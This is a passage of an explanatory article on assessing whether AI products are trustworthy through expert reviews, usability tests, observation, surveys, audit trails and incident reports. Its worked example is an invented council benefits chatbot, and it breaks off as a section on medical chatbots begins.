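# Assessing whether an AI product is trustworthy: expert reviews, usability tests, observation, surveys, audit trails and incident reports

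## What the assessment is meant to establish

Assessing whether an AI product is trustworthy means gathering evidence on how far people can rely on it for a particular job. AI developers often judge their models by counting right answers on fixed sets of questions. Interface designers and safety engineers have older methods, based on studying how people use a technology and reviewing records of what went wrong.

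Six of those methods can also be used to assess AI products. In an expert review, specialists inspect the product against guidelines or the steps of a task, with no users present. In a usability test, typical users attempt set tasks while observers record their success, errors and behaviour. In field observation, observers watch people work on their own tasks in their own setting. A survey collects opinions. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what the system received, did and produced, kept so that investigators can reconstruct events. Incident reports describe events in which use of the system contributed to harm, and near misses, in which people narrowly avoided harm.

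Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued for using this kind of evidence to assess AI, under the name Human-Centered AI.

### Human-Centered AI and its three aims

The goal of Human-Centered AI is technology that amplifies what people can do and leaves them in control of it. Its way of working, as Shneiderman describes it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2022), combines research on AI algorithms with user experience design methods.

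Engineers had long ranked automation on a single scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a widely cited version in 1978 with ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. On that scale, more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaces it with separate scales for automation and human control, and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both in complex and poorly understood tasks. A digital camera, for example, uses a lot of AI but still lets photographers take the picture they want. An airbag needs high automation and almost no human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Boeing's 737 MAX is his example of excessive automation. Its designers believed that an automatic flight-control system could not fail, so the user manual did not describe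 it and pilots were not trained to override it.

Shneiderman wants systems that are reliable, safe and trustworthy, and he makes different people responsible for each quality. Reliability comes from the software team's technical practices. Safety comes from managers, who set budgets and decide how openly the organisation deals with its failures. For trustworthiness, he relies on independent bodies to review a product's design, operation and maintenance. He expanded this scheme into 15 recommendations, which *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020) lists in three groups of five.

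| Aim | Level of practice | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Software team | Audit trails and analysis tools; software engineering workflows; verification and validation testing; bias testing; explainable user interfaces |
| Safe | Organisation | Leadership commitment to safety; hiring and training oriented to safety; extensive reporting of failures and near misses; internal review boards; alignment with industry standards |
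| Trustworthy | Independent oversight across an industry | Government regulation; external audits by accounting firms; insurers that compensate for AI failures; non-governmental and civil society organisations; professional organisations and research institutes |

Shneiderman's summary in Communications of the ACM presents these proposals as a way to start discussions that could lead to validated practices. Sceptics doubt that firms under commercial pressure will keep to them.

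His use of "trustworthy" is also narrower than an assessor needs. He starts from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's view that trust grows out of shared norms within a community, so he looks to respected overseers to supply it. But an overseer can approve a bad product, and a small company can build a good one that nobody has certified, so a certificate is one piece of evidence and the assessor still has to examine the product.

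### Where the six methods come from

Two of the six methods are among the 15 headings on Shneiderman's list. Audit trails, modeled on the flight data recorder in civil aviation, are first, and reports of failures and near misses are eighth. Expert reviews, usability tests, field observation and surveys are not in any of the headings. They belong to the design tradition that he wants to join to AI.

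*Managing Design Processes* (2016), a textbook chapter on interface design, counts expert reviews and usability testing together as one of four pillars of successful interface development, and it also recommends ethnographic observation. Shneiderman did his doctoral research on data structures and only later learned to run experiments on human subjects, from the psychologist Richard Mayer. In *Human Centered AI* (2021), he says that he still uses naturalistic observation, usability studies and case studies that follow users at work for weeks, alongside controlled experiments. Surveys have a smaller role. In *Technology Design to Support Caring for and Learning from Older Adults*, he lists them with observations and interviews as ways to find out what users need. Using surveys to ask people whether they trust a finished product is different and riskier.

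Shneiderman's 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*, brings the two traditions together. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) notes that the chapter on reliable systems stresses user experience evaluation over the developer's intuition about what makes software understandable. The chapter "Assessing Trustworthiness" is in the last part, "Where Do We Go from Here?", which the reviewer describes as recommendations for future research. That placement fits Shneiderman's complaint in his 2021 essay that more than 400 reports on responsible AI were full of general principles, such as "mitigate social biases", while software engineers still lacked assessment criteria to tell them when they had done a good job.

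### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Take an invented product, the benefits assistant. A software company developed it and put it on the market, which makes that company the provider. A city council uses it in its work and is the deployer. Members of the public ask the chatbot about housing benefit, a payment that helps people on low incomes with their rent, in 40,000 conversations a month. The assistant also advises the council's 60 caseworkers. A caseworker enters the facts of a claim, the assistant returns advice on whether the claimant is eligible, and the caseworker follows the advice or overrides it. (These figures are invented, as is every later figure about the assistant.)

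Trustworthiness is a property of the system. It is how far the system deserves to be relied on by stated users, for a stated task, in stated conditions. The assistant could be trustworthy for a caseworker who has the regulations open, but untrustworthy for a tenant who reads the same answer on a phone at a bus stop. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, a classification the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shares, and reliance is what the person does with the output.

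Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that some researchers use "trustworthiness" to mean an objective attribute of the thing people trust, while others use it to mean a person's perception of that attribute. The second sense causes trouble for an assessment because a product could then become more trustworthy simply by being more persuasive.

Tad Hirsch of Northeastern University raised a more serious objection to treating trustworthiness as a property at all. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), he argued that trust arises in practice and is not built into technical artefacts. In his example of software that scores school essays, trustworthiness matters most when someone disputes a score, and then the fairness of the teachers and the school board is in question along with the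 algorithm. The definition above partly answers him, since it includes the users and the conditions. A quick appeals process is one such condition, so the same chatbot may deserve reliance at a council that has one and not at a council that does not.

People may trust a system that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does. Tesla's "Autopilot" is an example of undeserved trust. Shneiderman argues that the name suggests more capability than the car has, and that drivers could become less vigilant because the design let them ignore warnings to pay attention to the road. In its report on a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised automation that companies introduce "because we can".

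The opposite case, in which people ignore a good tool, is easier to miss because it causes no crash. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) cites several studies in which a system's actual quality was not enough to make people think highly of it. In one, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it and often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had also seen the algorithm do better than the human.

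Reliance can also differ from trust. A caseworker who distrusts the assistant may still copy its advice when there are thirty claims to clear before the end of the day, while a colleague who trusts it may check every answer because the council's rules require it. An assessor therefore has to watch what people do to learn how much they rely on the assistant. Over-reliance means following output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Smashing Magazine's *The Psychology Of Trust In AI* (2025) illustrates over-reliance with people who follow faulty AI navigation into a field or accept a fictional legal brief as fact.

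The aim is calibrated trust, which is high where the system performs well and low where it does not. Suppose the assistant handles ordinary tenancies well but often makes mistakes on claims from self-employed people. A caseworker with calibrated trust would readily accept its advice on ordinary tenancies and look up the rule when a claimant is self-employed. A campaign to raise confidence in the assistant for every kind of claim would make this caseworker worse at the job.

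### Why a benchmark score leaves the question open

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Suppose the provider reports that the model behind the benefits assistant scores 95% on a benchmark of questions about benefits law (an invented score). The council would be right to ask for this score. Shneiderman includes benchmark tests among the technical practices that make a system reliable, and a good interface can't make up for an assistant that is wrong half the time. But the score doesn't cover most of what the council needs to know.

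Success on a test may not carry over to real use. Katherine Heller, of Duke University and Google, gave the National Academies workshop an example from medicine. Developers typically train models to identify serious skin lesions using clinical images of patients who have had surgery for them. The models then rely heavily on the surgical scars and have trouble with patients who need an operation but have not yet had one. Benchmark questions about benefits similarly supply details that real questions leave out. A benchmark author writes "a single tenant aged 34 with savings of £7,000", while a real tenant writes that her sister has moved in and the letter says something about a deduction.

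Conditions also change after the test. Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, predicted flu outbreaks from what people searched for. It worked for a while, but then people began to search differently, Google revised its search algorithms, and the predictions failed badly enough that Google shut the project down. Similarly, the benefits assistant's score from February is based on the rules in force then, and may no longer be accurate if the council changes its rates in April.

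An AI product can also give different answers to the same question. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes the output of AI systems as probabilistic and dependent on context, unlike the deterministic, predictable output of older software. One correct answer on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the next tenant who asks the same thing in other words will get a correct answer.

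The largest gap concerns people. The benchmark measures the model, and the council is buying a product that caseworkers will use to make decisions, and people working with a model often do worse than the model's score would suggest. The share of advice that is both wrong and followed depends on two quantities:

wrong advice followed = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − share of wrong advice that users reject)

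Suppose two versions of the assistant, again with invented figures, each give 1,000 pieces of advice. Version A is right 95% of the time, so it gives 50 pieces of wrong advice. Its answers are short and confidently worded, and caseworkers reject only 20% of the wrong ones, so 40 end up in decisions. Version B is right 92% of the time, so it gives 80 pieces of wrong advice. It shows the rule behind each answer, and caseworkers reject 90% of the wrong ones, so 8 end up in decisions. Version A scores three points higher on the benchmark but leads to five times as many wrong decisions in the council's office.

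Research on trustworthy AI has tended to focus on what benchmarks can measure. Mehrotra and colleagues examined 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found that the work often puts technical precision ahead of social and ethical considerations. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) argues that the usual principles of trustworthy AI centre on the technology, even though trust is a judgement people make. In *Letting Go of the Numbers*, Smith argues that people's trust is complex, transient, personal and hard to measure, but that an AI system's trustworthiness can be measured if the evidence comes from the context of use and includes both qualitative and quantitative work.

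### Four claims about the benefits assistant

Before assessors can test the claim that "the benefits assistant is trustworthy", they have to break it into narrower claims. Each must name a user, a task, the conditions and a threshold, so that evidence could show it to be false.

Safety engineers already work in a similar way. At the National Academies workshop, Deborah Prince of Underwriters Laboratories, a product-safety organisation, described UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. Designers who follow it write a safety case, a structured narrative that covers scenarios and risks and gives credible proof that the system can cope with them. Mark Sendak of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation said his team had worked with front-line hospital staff to develop something similar for a tool that identifies patients at high risk of sepsis.

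For the benefits assistant the council could settle on these four claims (all thresholds invented):

1. Public answers: members of the public who ask about their own entitlement, on their own device and without help from staff, come away with the correct next step in at least 85% of conversations. The threshold applies separately to people writing in a second language.
2. Wrong advice: caseworkers who assess claims at their normal pace reject at least 90% of wrong eligibility advice.
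3. Right advice: caseworkers who assess claims at their normal pace follow at least 95% of right eligibility advice.
4. Harm: when members of the public use the live service to decide whether and when to claim, its answers contribute to lost money or a missed deadline in no more than 1 conversation in 10,000, over any three months.

The assessment has to show both that caseworkers reject the assistant's wrong advice and that they follow its right advice, because only someone who can tell good advice from bad will do both. A caseworker who ignores the assistant rejects all of its wrong advice, and one who follows it without reading follows all of its right advice.

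The organisation sets thresholds by deciding how much error it can bear. Suppose 60 caseworkers each get 20 pieces of advice a day and 5% of the advice is wrong, which makes 60 wrong pieces a day. If caseworkers reject 90% of them, 6 reach a decision, and if they reject 70%, 18 do. A council whose later checks can catch and correct about 6 wrong decisions a day has a reason to write 90% into the claim. (These figures are invented.) The harm threshold works out at 12 cases in three months, or 1 in 10,000 of the 120,000 conversations that the public side of the service handles in that time. It is for the council to decide whether 12 is acceptable, preferably before anyone has seen the results.

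The numbers should depend on the stakes. Bakul Patel of the US Food and Drug Administration told the same workshop that his agency sorts health software by how critical the patient's situation is and how much weight the software's information carries. A wrong answer about the council's opening hours and a wrong answer about eligibility differ on both factors. Shneiderman puts legal and financial systems in a middle band of "consequential applications", below life-critical ones such as pacemakers. He suggests that an alert decision maker in this band may have time to reflect on a recommendation or consult a colleague. That assumption needs checking for the benefits assistant. The caseworker claims include the words "at their normal pace" because a test with unlimited time would not show whether caseworkers have time to do this in practice.

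None of the six methods can settle all four claims. Opinions are evidence about trust, behaviour is evidence about reliance, and records of events show what happened in service, including events no tester thought to stage. Heller said at the workshop that asking people is the easiest way to assess trustworthiness, but that it is hard to know which people to ask. Survey answers also describe only trust, so the assessor has to compare them with results from the other methods.

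| Method | When the assessor uses it | What it records | Claims it can bear on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Before users see the product | Opinion (specialists') | All four, by finding likely causes of failure; it gives no rates |
| Usability test | Before launch and after major changes | Behaviour | Public answers; wrong advice; right advice |
| Field observation | During a pilot and in live use | Behaviour | Wrong advice and right advice, under real working conditions |
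| Survey | During a pilot and in live use | Opinion (users' and the public's) | None directly; shows whether trust matches the other results |
| Audit trail | From the first live conversation | Events | Wrong advice and right advice, once a reviewer has judged the advice; harm |
| Incident reports | Throughout live use | Events | Harm |

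## Reviewing the product with experts before users see it

An expert review comes first because it costs little and catches faults that would otherwise waste test participants' time. Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, put the cost of a usability test with only five participants at $10,000 to $50,000. A council about to buy the benefits assistant could have four people inspect it for a day or two before any tenant or caseworker tries it.

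### The procedure

1. Choose the reviewers. The group needs people who know interfaces, people who know the subject and people who know the lives of those the product will affect. For the benefits assistant, that could mean two interface specialists, an experienced benefits officer and an adviser from a tenants' organisation. An interface specialist can see that a button is hard to find, but probably won't notice that the advice misstates the rule on savings.
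2. Choose the standard. This can be a list of design principles, the steps of a task or a set of guidelines for AI products. With a standard, a reviewer has to explain what is wrong with a screen and can't just dislike it.
3. Inspect separately. Each reviewer goes through the same screens alone and writes down every problem, where it is and which part of the standard it breaks. With an AI product, reviewers should ask each question several times in different words and save the answers, because the next answer may differ. Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, describe a quicker variant in which the experts look for problems together and only rate them alone. It saves time, but people who inspect together tend to look at the same things.
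4. Merge the findings. One person combines the lists and removes duplicates. A problem that only one reviewer reported stays on the list, since it may be one that only the benefits officer could have spotted.
5. Rate severity. Each reviewer rates every problem on the merged list, including those that others found, and the group then discusses the differences. On the usual scale, 0 means that the reviewer doesn't consider it a problem at all, 1 is cosmetic, 2 is minor, 3 is major and 4 is a catastrophe that the provider must fix before release.
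6. Fix and recheck. The provider repairs the product and a reviewer repeats the steps that exposed each problem. Reviewers should also go back to some screens that passed, because a change to an AI model or its instructions can spoil answers that used to be right.

### Heuristic evaluation and the cognitive walkthrough

Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich introduced heuristic evaluation in 1990. Reviewers check each screen against a short list of rules of thumb, called heuristics. Under Nielsen's ten heuristics, a good interface shows users what is happening, uses words they know, lets them undo actions and leave, behaves consistently, prevents errors, doesn't make them remember things from one screen to the next, offers shortcuts to experienced users, leaves out clutter, helps people recover from errors and provides help. Suppose a tenant's sister has moved in, and the assistant tells the tenant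 that "a non-dependant deduction may apply". The sentence may be correct, but it breaks the rule about using words that people know.

Zhong and colleagues report that in one of the original studies, a single reviewer found 20% to 50% of the known problems, and five reviewers together found 55% to 90%. Training also mattered in a follow-up study, where three to five usability specialists found 74% to 87% of the problems, while five people without that background found about half.

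In a cognitive walkthrough, reviewers follow a task instead of a list of principles. They write down the correct steps and, at each one, ask four questions about someone new to the product. Will she be trying to do this? Will she notice the control she needs? Will she realise that it does what she wants? After using it, will she see that it worked? For the tenant whose sister has moved in, the correct step is to choose "Report a change of circumstances", but she may not think of her sister's arrival as a change in her circumstances. A reviewer who checks each screen against the ten heuristics could easily miss this problem, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

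Chatbots make walkthroughs harder because the assistant's reply partly determines the next step. Reviewers have to walk through the same task several times, with different opening questions.

### Guidelines for AI products

Both methods date from when software was more predictable. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, point out that AI products easily break two of the older principles, consistency and error prevention, because their behaviour changes and they often make mistakes. The team, most of them at Microsoft, collected 168 recommendations from industry, public articles and research papers, and reduced them to 18 guidelines. The table lists shortened versions, with a check for the benefits assistant based on each group of guidelines.

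| Stage of use | Guidelines | A check on the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1. Make clear what the system can do. 2. Make clear how well it can do it. | Does the first screen warn caseworkers about mistakes on self-employed claims? |
| During interaction | 3. Act or interrupt at a suitable moment. 4. Show information that fits the task. 5. Match social norms. 6. Mitigate social biases. | Does a tenant who writes in a second language get an equally full answer? |
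| When the system is wrong | 7. Make it easy to call up. 8. Make it easy to dismiss. 9. Make it easy to correct. 10. When in doubt about the user's goal, ask or do less. 11. Make clear why the system did what it did. | Can a caseworker correct a wrong income figure without starting again? |
| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions. 13. Learn from the user's behaviour. 14. Update and adapt cautiously. 15. Encourage specific feedback. 16. Show how the user's actions will affect later behaviour. 17. Provide overall settings. 18. Tell users about changes. | Does the assistant tell caseworkers when the council loads new rates in April? |

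Amershi and colleagues tested whether the guidelines fitted real products by asking 49 practitioners to inspect AI features in 20 popular products, including email programs, navigation apps and voice assistants. The practitioners reported 313 cases in which a feature followed a guideline and 277 in which it broke one. Guideline 11, on explaining why the system did what it did, was among the most frequently broken. One participant complained that a navigation app always labelled its route the best without giving the criteria.

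Participants had trouble assessing Guidelines 10 and 14 in a single short session, because they needed to know when the system was uncertain or see it change. They also disagreed about bias. One thought a navigation app's information could not be biased, while another noticed that users could not set a slower walking speed, so the app was designed as if they were all healthy. This disagreement is a practical reason to include affected people among the reviewers.

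The study shows that practitioners can recognise the guidelines in real products. It didn't test whether people should rely more on products that follow them. None of the 18 guidelines covers whether an answer is correct, so the benefits officer has to check that separately.

The list is also older than today's chatbots. Its makers dropped a recommendation that a bot should make clear it isn't human, because it applied to only one kind of AI, and they merged the recommendation about handing over to a person into Guideline 10. Reviewers of a public chatbot should check for both separately. Newer work fills some of the other gaps. Xu (2025), in *A User Experience 3.0 (UX 3.0) Paradigm Framework*, adds control, privacy and decision-making authority to the list of users' needs, but leaves the specific evaluation criteria to future work.

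*Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) extends the older heuristics to the screens used by agents, which are AI systems that operate software on a user's behalf. For example, it recommends creating explicit commands for procedures that an agent will repeat, which today are often described only in help text. Rules like this should make an agent less likely to press the wrong button, but they don't cover when it should stop and ask the user. Reviewers need to check that separately, for example by testing whether the agent asks before it submits a claim.

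A council can also write its own standard. Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this for product configurators, the websites where customers design products such as a bicycle or a tie. They drew 18 questions from earlier research, such as whether users can change an earlier choice without losing their work.

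### One screen of the benefits assistant

The following example review of one screen is invented, including the screen, the findings and the ratings. A caseworker has entered a claim from a self-employed tenant. The assistant's panel shows "Eligible: £94.20 a week" in green. Below it are a large "Accept" button, a small "Override" link and a "Why this result?" link.

| Finding | What it breaks | Severity | Repair |
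|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant hasn't sent recent accounts. The assistant has used last year's income, and nothing on the screen reveals this. | Heuristic on showing users what is happening | 4 | Show the assumed income and hold back the advice until the caseworker confirms it |
| "Why this result?" opens a general page about housing benefit. | Guideline 11 | 3 | Show the rule and the figures behind this result |
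| Accepting takes one click. Overriding takes a separate form and a 50-word reason. | Guideline 8 | 3 | Let caseworkers override with one click and choose a reason from a short list |

Only the benefits officer found the missing accounts. The interface specialists saw a clear, tidy panel and had no reason to ask where the income figure came from. Both specialists initially rated the override form 2 because the link worked and the form was short. The benefits officer rated it 3 because a caseworker with thirty claims to clear would accept doubtful advice to avoid the form, and the others came to agree with her.

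All three findings give the council reason to doubt the claim that caseworkers will reject at least 90% of wrong advice.

### A real case from compliance software

Real products also hide things like this from their users. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) examines two EU-funded platforms that help small and medium-sized companies show that they comply with cybersecurity rules. A company answers questions about its practices. When someone saves an answer, the software copies it and its supporting document to every question it treats as related, including questions under other laws and standards. An AI assistant suggests further links between questions, and each link a user accepts can make the next answer spread further.

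In an example from Kekatos and colleagues, an employee answers "yes" to a question about whether the company's risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and attaches a scan report. The software then writes "yes" under three more questions and attaches the same report to each. If the scan covered only one of the product's three components, the mistake appears in four places. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that one answer can support at most 1 + k × (F − 1) claims, where F is the number of sets of rules the company has to meet and k is the average number of links from a question to each further set. With four sets of rules and an average of three links, one answer could support up to ten claims.

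They explain the fault with Nielsen's heuristics. Users don't see that one answer has been copied into other questions, and they can't confirm or refuse each copy, so the design fails to show what is happening, give users control or prevent errors. Their main fix is to ask users to confirm each copy that would overwrite an existing answer or fill in a mandatory question from an optional one.

The two platforms are their own, and they could read the code, so there is little doubt that the copying happens. But they ran no user study and don't know how many companies have made false claims because of it.

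### How far reviewers disagree

Two competent reviewers who inspect the same product usually report different lists of problems, which researchers call the evaluator effect. A common measure of agreement is the number of problems both reviewers found divided by the number at least one found. If each reports 10 problems and 4 are the same, they agree on 4 out of 16, or 25%.

*The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, an article from the user-research firm MeasuringU, reports that agreement between evaluators ranges from 5% to 65% across several evaluation methods. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* puts the average at about 17% when evaluators choose their own methods, tasks and users. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found that both novice and experienced evaluators differed in the problems they noticed and in how severe they rated them.

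Evaluators disagree even when they look at the same evidence. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators watch the same videos of usability tests. Together they found 93 problems, of which 20% were noticed by all four and 46% by only one. Agreement was better on severe problems, of which 41% were noticed by all four and 22% by only one. Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026), in *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, asked 17 people with design backgrounds which of two similar websites was more usable. Their agreement was 0.308 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

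Some of the disagreement between reviewers may come from how problems are counted. Someone has to decide whether "unclear button" and "users won't know how to continue" are the same problem, and MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* found that only one of the studies it examined had defined how to do this. Even so, a council shouldn't be very reassured when a single reviewer reports no problems.

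Reviewers also raise false alarms. Zhong and colleagues hired ten freelance experts to inspect two phone apps, five for each. The experts reported 156 different problems, and the researchers judged 9 of them, or 6%, not to be problems. The true share could be higher, since the researchers made the judgement and no users took part.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can inspect a product in minutes, and several teams have tested how well this works. They typically give the model the heuristics and screenshots or a recording, and ask it to report violations. *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a careful method in which the model checks one heuristic at a time, each explained by a plain question, such as whether users can easily undo an action. The method then merges duplicate problems before the model ranks them by severity.

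The best-known results seem to contradict each other. In the study of the two phone apps, Zhong and colleagues also gave screenshots to GPT-4, which found 73% of the problems in one app and 77% in the other, while the five experts together found 57% and 63%. Guerino and colleagues gave GPT-4o 20 screenshots of a Brazilian website about mining, and it found only 14 (21%) of the 66 problems that three experts had found earlier.

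Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as the full list of problems. Zhong and colleagues included every valid problem the model found, which raised the model's score and lowered the experts'. Guerino and colleagues used only the experts' list, although GPT-4o had also found 27 valid problems that the experts had missed. Adding those 27 brings the list to 93 problems, of which GPT-4o found 44% and the experts 71%, a much smaller gap. The experts in the phone app study were also weaker than usual. They earned $30 each, and on average one expert found only about 18% of the problems, below the range in the early studies.

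False alarms were a bigger problem for the models than for people. About a third of GPT-4's findings on the phone apps (95 of 279) were not problems. For example, it flagged the phone's own Wi-Fi icon as if it were part of the app. For GPT-4o, the share was 40% (27 of 68). Nine of those 27 reported missing feedback or confirmation, which a still picture could not have shown but the researchers found when they tried the website.

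The models also missed problems that matter a lot in a product like the benefits assistant. GPT-4 found 6 of the 13 problems that involved more than one screen, such as a term that changes halfway through a task, while the experts found 11. GPT-4o was weak at finding problems with user control and efficiency, and found none in how the website helped people recover from errors.

Later studies gave models more information. Lubos and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash screen recordings of 16 configurators. The model reported 148 problems. At least two of three human reviewers found 88.5% of them plausible, but all three gave the same verdict on only 54.1%. The model sometimes failed to recognise a control that had an icon but no label, or reported a missing progress bar where the site already showed progress in another way. The study didn't measure how many problems the model missed.

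Gao and colleagues tested agents that could click through a website. They planted faults that broke Ben Shneiderman's "golden rules" of interface design and asked five models to score the faulty and original versions. Two did worse than chance at telling them apart, and the other three did only slightly better. Special training helped, but even the best trained model scored only 0.632 out of 1.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, tested whether the models' reports were useful to people who repair products. Eight models explored 41 websites and wrote reports, and a coding agent then changed each site based on the reports. The average quality score rose slightly, from 3.27 out of 5 to between 3.41 and 3.49. Chatbots and dashboards still scored lower than most other kinds of site after the repairs, which is relevant to the benefits assistant because it is a chatbot with a caseworker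 panel.

Repeating the review doesn't fully solve these problems. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt (2025) had GPT-4o review the same code repeatedly. Its answers about whether a problem existed matched 84% of the time, but its severity ratings varied more.

All of these models now have stronger successors, so the hit rates are probably out of date. A council can still use a model as an extra reviewer, as long as the model is given the whole task rather than single screens and a person checks every finding on the live product. The model shouldn't replace the benefits officer or the tenants' adviser.

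### How often users will meet a problem

Reviewers, human or not, can predict problems but can't show how often users will run into them. MeasuringU points out that inspection finds problems in advanced or rarely used parts of a product, which users are less likely to reach in a test. This is useful when a rare problem does serious harm, but it also means that a long list of findings doesn't prove a product is bad.

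Together, the 60 caseworkers get 1,200 pieces of advice a day. If 1% of claims lack recent accounts, the assistant guesses an income 12 times a day, and if 10% do, 120 times (all figures are invented). The council can look up that percentage in its claims records. But the reviewers can't say how many caseworkers would notice that the income was a year old, so someone has to watch caseworkers use the assistant to find out.

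## Testing the product with users on set tasks

A usability test provides counts that an expert review can't. For the benefits assistant, it is most relevant to the claim about public answers, which requires that at least 85% of conversations leave people with the correct next step.

### The procedure

1. Recruit people like the real users. The council needs tenants who claim housing benefit or may soon have to, including some who write in a second language, because the claim applies the threshold to them separately. Online panels are quicker but tend to supply practised computer users. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, participants needed English as a first language and at least 200 earlier studies on the same panel. Of the 180 who took part, 91 used generative AI every day.
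2. Write tasks with known right answers. Each task describes a situation and leaves the participant to decide what to ask. At least two benefits officers should answer it separately, and the assessor should rewrite or drop any task on which they disagree. A few trial sessions will expose instructions that people misread.
3. Choose a comparison group. A success rate of 80% may be good or bad, depending on how people manage without the product. The assessor should randomly assign some participants to use whatever they would otherwise use, such as the council's website, and they may do better than expected. In *CIVI* (2026), a test of AI systems on civic information, five people with a search engine and unlimited time answered 92.67% of 150 questions correctly, while the best of ten models scored 77.33% on the same questions. The assessor should also give the tasks straight to the assistant,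 with no user involved, to find out how much goes missing when people have to do the asking.
4. Run the sessions. In a thinking-aloud session, participants say what they are looking for and what they make of each answer, which helps to explain their mistakes. But talking slows people down and may make them more careful. It's better to measure success and time in silent sessions, and to hold a few thinking-aloud sessions as well to find causes. The observer doesn't help in either.
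5. Score success, time and errors. Scorers compare what each participant would do next with the agreed answer, without knowing which group the participant was in. They should sort errors by consequence, since a wasted phone call is less serious than a missed deadline. A satisfaction questionnaire can't replace this score.
6. Read the transcripts for causes. In each failed conversation, the reader looks for the point where it went wrong. The tenant may have left out a fact that the assistant never asked for. The assistant may have had all the facts and still given a wrong answer, or it may have given the right answer in the fourth paragraph, where the tenant didn't see it. Each of these needs a different repair.

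### What changes when the product is an AI system

A chatbot's answers to the same message vary, so the assessor should save every conversation in full and resend some of the participants' messages. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) sent each chatbot the original message two more times to measure this variation.

Participants also word their requests differently, so the test has to let them use their own words. If the task sheet contains a well-formed question, people will copy it, and the test will measure how well the assistant answers the assessor's question. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague or mistaken concern and a problem that a clinician could work on. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. The paper cites an older study of 80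 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A benefits officer on the phone does something similar when she asks who else lives in the flat.

Mistakes are harder for users to notice because a chatbot words its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play customers of an airline or a shop and get help from an AI agent. A program then checked whether the company's database was in the correct state afterwards. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to have been successful. Some of the tasks and checks had known faults, so the participants weren't wrong every time. Still, customers see the agent's polite confirmation but not the database, so an assessor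 who only asks "Did you get what you needed?" will miss many failures. Assessors should also give participants the correct answers before they leave, or some will go home with wrong advice about their own benefits.

The provider may update the model during the study. The council should ask the provider to keep one version until the last session, and should record the version with every conversation. If the provider can't do that, the assessor can send the assistant the same 20 questions each morning and look for sudden changes in the answers. Testing all the groups on the same days also helps, because an update then won't affect only one group. Seeded errors, which the next section covers, need the same precautions.

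### One test task for the benefits assistant

This task, its rules and the sample answers are invented. The participant reads the task on paper, so that she can't paste its wording into the assistant, and uses the assistant on her own phone. People who will write to the assistant in English as a second language get the task sheet in their first language, so that they have to find the English words themselves.

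> You are 41 and work 18 hours a week in a bakery. You rent a two-bedroom flat and get housing benefit. Eleven days ago your sister Dana moved into the spare room because her tenancy had ended. She works full time and doesn't pay you anything. She might stay until the summer. Yesterday you got a letter about this year's rent increase. Use the assistant to find out whether any of this affects your benefit and what, if anything, you need to do. Stop when you know what you would do next.

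The words "change of circumstances" don't appear on the sheet because they are the label on the button the tenant has to find. The letter about the rent is a distraction, since in this invented scheme the landlord reports rent increases and the tenant doesn't need to act.

When she stops, the participant puts the phone away and writes down what she would do next and by when. Two benefits officers have agreed that the right answer is to tell the council, within one month of Dana's arrival, that she has moved in. An answer scores 1 if it contains the action and a time that meets the deadline, and 0 otherwise. Scorers also flag an answer as "harmful" if acting on it would make the tenant miss the deadline. They record the time from the first message to the last, but it doesn't affect the score.

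| Participant's answer | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Fill in the form this weekend to say Dana lives here now." | 1 | Right action, in time |
| "Nothing. She isn't paying me, so it doesn't count." | 0, harmful | The tenant would not report the change |
| "Tell them about Dana once we know if she's staying." | 0, harmful | Summer is after the deadline |
| "Ring the council tomorrow about the rent letter." | 0 | Wrong problem, although an officer might ask who lives in the flat |

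Two people score each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. They score what the participant wrote, even if the assistant gave the right advice, because the council's claim is about what people understand after using the assistant.

### What happened when the public used medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether a chatbot helps members of the public decide what to do next, which is close to the council's question. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

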